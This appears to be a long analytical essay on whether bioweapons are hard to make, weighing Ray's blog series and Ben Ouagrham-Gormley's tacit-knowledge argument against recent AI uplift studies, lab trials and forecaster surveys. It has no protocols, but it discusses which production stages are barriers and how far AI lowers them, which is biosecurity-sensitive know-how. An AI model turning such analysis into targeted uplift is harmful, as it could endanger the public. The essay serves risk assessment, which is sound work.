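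Ray finds no large-scale use of bioweapons in international warfare since the 1940s. Rhodesia used crude weapons against its own citizens in the 1970s, and South African operatives tried and failed to contaminate a refugee camp's water with cholera in 1989. More tentatively, she concludes that there were no close calls either, because even the countries with stockpiles hardly ever included them in war plans. But she also reports that during the Cuban missile crisis, someone loaded American planes, without authorization, with weapons carrying a virus that is usually not lethal. "Almost no close calls" would therefore be more accurate, and secret programs may have had others that nobody recorded. The dates in her table also need some care, because it ends the South African program in 1988, a year before the cholera attempt.

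Her first explanation is the difficulty she learned about from the book. This can explain why most states never had a useful weapon, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union, which did, never used theirs in war.

Her second explanation is a taboo, which she thinks could have come from a belief that biological weapons are unusually cruel, or from an old revulsion against poison and disease as treacherous ways to fight. She has doubts about both. Cold War governments planned to destroy whole cities with nuclear weapons, so concern for civilians can't have been what restrained them. The idea of treachery fits many cultures' rules of war, but it doesn't explain why the taboo has lasted now that people understand disease. Ray also doubts that a taboo would hold under pressure, citing the repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria, which she thinks has probably made later attacks easier.

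Ray's third explanation is that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and the series contains some evidence for it. Britain and the United States gave up their biological programs and relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence. The three countries that wanted biological weapons mainly for retaliation (Britain, the United States and Iraq) each had nuclear weapons or were trying to get them. The explanation fits the American case particularly well, since Meselson made much the same argument. But Ray never developed it. She had planned a post on nuclear weapons and a conclusion, but in July 2026 the series page on her blog still had only the first five posts, which include neither.

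## Are biotechnology and AI lowering the barrier, and what does that do to risk estimates?

Ray accepts most of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says about past programs. She says their main disagreement is about the dangers of biotechnology, which the book discusses only briefly. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley refers to "the so-called biotechnology revolution" and describes the years of unseen work behind achievements such as synthesizing poliovirus in a laboratory in 2002. Ray answers that early feats in biology naturally take experts years. Genome sequencing once took thousands of hours of lining up DNA letters by hand, and Ray includes a graph of how far its cost has fallen since it proved useful.

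Sequencing is a convenient example for her because it turns a sample into data, whereas a weapons program has to keep living material under control through many steps. Cheap equipment can also require skilled users. On the Hear This Idea podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a former student's dissertation on how far new technologies can work without human intervention. The student found that even PCR machines, which copy DNA and are standard in biology laboratories, automate only one step, and that people still have to solve the problems the machines create. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also describes a Belgian researcher who spent a year in New York learning a single manual step from the poliovirus work. He succeeded there but failed when he got home.

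But the poliovirus work is more than twenty years old, and Ray argued that such work gets easier. She asked how low the barrier was and how low it would get, without claiming it had already gone. She wrote that "somebody ought to keep track," and suggested studying hobbyists who do biology outside institutions, or machines that make biological products on demand from digital files.

### The sentence Ray calls the crux

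Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that expertise and its organizational setting will remain critically important barriers "unless future technologies can render biomaterials behavior predictable and controllable" and let scientists move easily from one agent to another. Ray quotes this with an ellipsis in place of the second condition. She calls the shortened claim the crux and agrees with it, but points out that predictable, controllable biology is exactly what synthetic biologists are trying to achieve.

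With both conditions in place, the kind of progress Ray describes would not be enough to refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Synthetic biologists might make one well-studied organism behave reliably, but a group that chose a different one would still have a lot to learn. The full sentence is therefore a safer prediction than Ray's version, though not a much more reassuring one. An attacker needs only one agent, so if technology made a single dangerous organism easy to work with, it would hardly matter that the skill didn't carry over to others.

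Ben Ouagrham-Gormley seems to weigh the conditions the same way. When her interviewer on Hear This Idea asked what technology would worry her, she named one that made agents behave predictably, including after release, and did not mention moving between agents. She added that it would solve one major problem but leave others. Ray's quotation is incomplete, but the omission only slightly weakens Ray's argument.

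A bigger weakness is that the sentence is only about organisms. A chatbot can't make a virus more predictable, but it might supply some of the expertise. The sentence is also hard to prove wrong, since a barrier can become much lower and still be "critically important".

Ray and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also differ on publication. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley opposes restrictions on publishing research. A paper contains only a fraction of what its authors know, so she thinks suppressing it does little to stop a weapons program. She argues that suppression also slows public health work, makes other countries suspicious of American motives, and reinforces the belief that instructions are enough to make a weapon. Ray's reservation is limited to the results of the tracking she wants, where she sees "obvious reasons to not necessarily publish all of these results." The book's argument doesn't fully address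 this concern, because a survey of which steps have become easy could help a group decide where to spend its effort, even if it wouldn't teach anyone a skill.

In the comments on Eukaryote Writes Blog, Ray agreed with alexeiturchin that biotechnology and the digital age would probably change the risk a lot. If they made it much greater, she expected the new threat to look different from conventional bioterrorism and to require different knowledge. This is a large concession, because the book's five programs would then be a poor guide to the future.

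### Would a chatbot have helped at Stepnogorsk?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has since applied her argument to AI. In the Hear This Idea interview, from the early days of ChatGPT, she says she can't rule out that someone will use AI to produce a biological weapon. But she objects that analysts treat every new technology as if it removed the whole barrier. She wants them to ask whether it helps by half a percent or by ten percent, and she accepts that ten percent would be a lot. She also wants them to consider who is using it. Libya, for example, acquired centrifuges for enriching uranium but left them in their crates because it had nobody who could operate them.

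She sets out the case more fully in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, an article published no later than August 2026 in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. De-skilling is the claim that new technology lets less trained people do work that once needed experts. Her best example against it is a Soviet anthrax weapon. Its designers, at an institute in Russia, sent samples and detailed instructions (400 pages, she says in the interview) to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory's staff tried for two years and failed. The designers then came to work beside them, but it still took three more years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

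She argues that AI output is more text of the same kind. A novice can't tell which instructions are wrong, and even correct ones don't give anyone laboratory skills or the judgment to adjust for local water and equipment. She also criticizes analysts for looking only at whether AI helps someone design an agent and ignoring the later stages of production, testing and weaponization. She doesn't call the technology harmless, but she would rather start by studying what scientists can do with AI than by regulating it.

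The comparison between Stepnogorsk and chatbots is weaker than the Stepnogorsk example. A user can ask a chatbot what went wrong, which the factory's staff couldn't do with their 400 pages, so a chatbot is a little like the visiting designers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that troubleshooting advice also contains errors a novice can't catch. That is a good reply as long as the errors are common, so part of her argument depends on how accurate the models are.

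In *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?*, Hiebert quotes authors from the research organization RAND, including its president, Jason Matheny. They accept that some groups can't get into the right laboratories, but say that because of technological advances "those barriers are falling apart."

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organization SecureBio, makes a more careful case. It sorts laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, running a protocol in order takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that no document describes takes years. The paper accepts that this last skill is a real barrier, but argues that people who cite "tacit knowledge" lump it together with the easy skills, and that some misuse would need only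 the easy ones.

The distinction is useful, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's broad use of the term makes the confusion more likely. Jia and colleagues' evidence is weaker. They cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly synthetic biology competition. Most of those people learned from teachers, which is how Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says people acquire tacit knowledge. The figures show that many people have basic skills, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could learn those skills alone with a chatbot. Jia and colleagues also mention teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home, the sort of hobbyist Ray wanted someone to study, but that is still far short of making a mass-casualty weapon.

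### Answering questions

AI models are already better than most experts at answering written questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in their own specialties on the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI.

AI can help novices a great deal with tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) with novices who had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biology problems related to biosecurity, with up to thirteen hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score for comparison. The models often did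 even better working alone, so the novices were not getting the best results from them. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point that a tool's usefulness depends on its user, but it also suggests that better interfaces or less human involvement would improve the results.

### Novices at the bench

The nonprofit Active Site tested whether this carries over to physical work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), it recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use AI models with the safety filters off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher or protocols. Three core tasks represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a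 virus common in gene therapy.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

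One of the core tasks was cell culture, which Ray had failed at despite some expert help. In the trial, 55.3% of novices with only the internet succeeded, compared with 68.8% of those with AI. The comparison with Ray isn't exact, because the trial's laboratory was better stocked and she suspected her own cells were of poor quality. But the result still weakens the lesson she drew from her failure. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed without one.

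The rest of the trial fits the book's argument better. Most participants could learn one technique, but few could do three. The low completion rate is only partly reassuring, because one novice in seventeen finished the core tasks after at most 156 hours in the laboratory, and a group looking for talent would keep that person and drop the others.

Participants in both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they lacked the chance to watch someone do the work. When an interviewer imagined an assistant that could look at a dish and judge whether the cells were healthy, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted it was possible. By 2025, 60% of the AI group were uploading images for analysis, but people who uploaded more did no better at cell culture, so her doubt about the usefulness of such a tool held up in this trial.

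In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) further challenged her explanation for why novices fail. It reanalyzed the trial for SecureBio and RAND, using the AI group's transcripts and notebooks from the DNA assembly task. The original coding implied that 56 people chose the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which looked like a failure of hand skills. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials. Only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

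The models had often given bad advice on a part of the task that needed no hand skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had correctly predicted that novices would miss such errors. But Rodriguez and colleagues also find that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so that part of the barrier was a temporary software fault. The 41% is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work.

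### Trained people and whole programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's sub-experts, who have scientific training but have never worked on weapons, are better placed than novices to use AI, because they can ask precise questions and recognize a bad answer. The evidence on sub-experts comes mostly from planning exercises. According to Hiebert, OpenAI found in 2024 that GPT-4 gave people only a marginal advantage over internet searches. But two years later, in its safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable, and nobody had to carry them out.

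Trained people are also the ones whose use of AI has raised alarms. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for risky biological research. The company blocked the chats. The cases show that some people with the training to do such research are interested in it, but they don't show how much Claude would have helped them.

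The trials provide the least evidence about running a whole program. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. The trials did not test anything like the later stages of making a weapon, and no ethical trial could. Developers have begun to test longer stretches of laboratory work in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a workflow OpenAI's model could carry out alone. If automated laboratories could do the same in reality, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter less. Scaling up, coordinating specialists and keeping the work hidden would still be problems, and the book's argument is strongest on these.

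### Turning difficulty into a probability

Ray never puts a number on the risk, so readers can't tell how much her change of mind should change theirs. For rare events, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. The difficulty of the work lowers the chance of success, and alarm may raise the number of attempts by attracting new programs. The inputs in this table are invented for illustration, except 1.42, which is the trial's estimate for a typical task.

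| Assumption | Serious attempts per year | Chance each succeeds | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons are fairly easy | 0.2 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Weapons are ten times harder | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Same, and alarm doubles the attempts | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Same, and AI multiplies success by 1.42 at each of five stages | 0.4 | about 0.58% | about 0.23% |

Someone who believed the first row and was then persuaded by the book would cut their estimate by nine-tenths. Doubling the number of attempts would reverse only a little of that cut. Small improvements from AI could still matter, as the last row shows, because 1.42 to the fifth power is nearly six, which is enough to reverse most of the cut.

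That row is pessimistic because it assumes that AI helps equally at every stage, including those nobody has tested, and that the gains multiply. The gains didn't multiply in the trial, where Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made people 1.32 times as likely to complete the three core tasks together, less than the figure for a single task. The table also treats all attackers alike. If AI does nothing for most novices but helps a few trained people a lot, which is possible, the average would hide the group that matters. The table also leaves out how many people a successful attack would kill, which could change the estimate more than anything it includes.

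### What forecasters made of the trial

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results and to estimate the risk of a major outbreak. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a median forecast that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. The virologists' mistake resembles that of the weapons veterans who at first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that making an anthrax weapon was easy.

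The median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After hearing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median to 0.2%. This matches the first row of the table only by coincidence, because the forecasters were also counting laboratory accidents. Counting accidents helps explain why such a surprising result changed their estimates so little, since a novice's trouble with cell culture is almost no evidence about the chance of a leak from a professional laboratory.

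Parry and colleagues also asked what would follow if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and only 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. Both figures are close to what you would get if a third of the original 0.3% rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest stayed fixed. That split gives a rough idea of how much of the danger the forecasters attribute to the skills the trial measured, though they may not have reasoned that way, and some probably took a better result as a sign that AI would help experts too.

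The forecasters expected slow progress, with 7% of novices succeeding with AI if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests the 7% figure is too low, since newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held people back. But the forecasters' estimates differed from one another far more than from the trial's results. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates for 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. The range narrowed in the second survey, after they had seen the results and each other's answers, and some of the narrowing may be due to forecasters moving toward the group.
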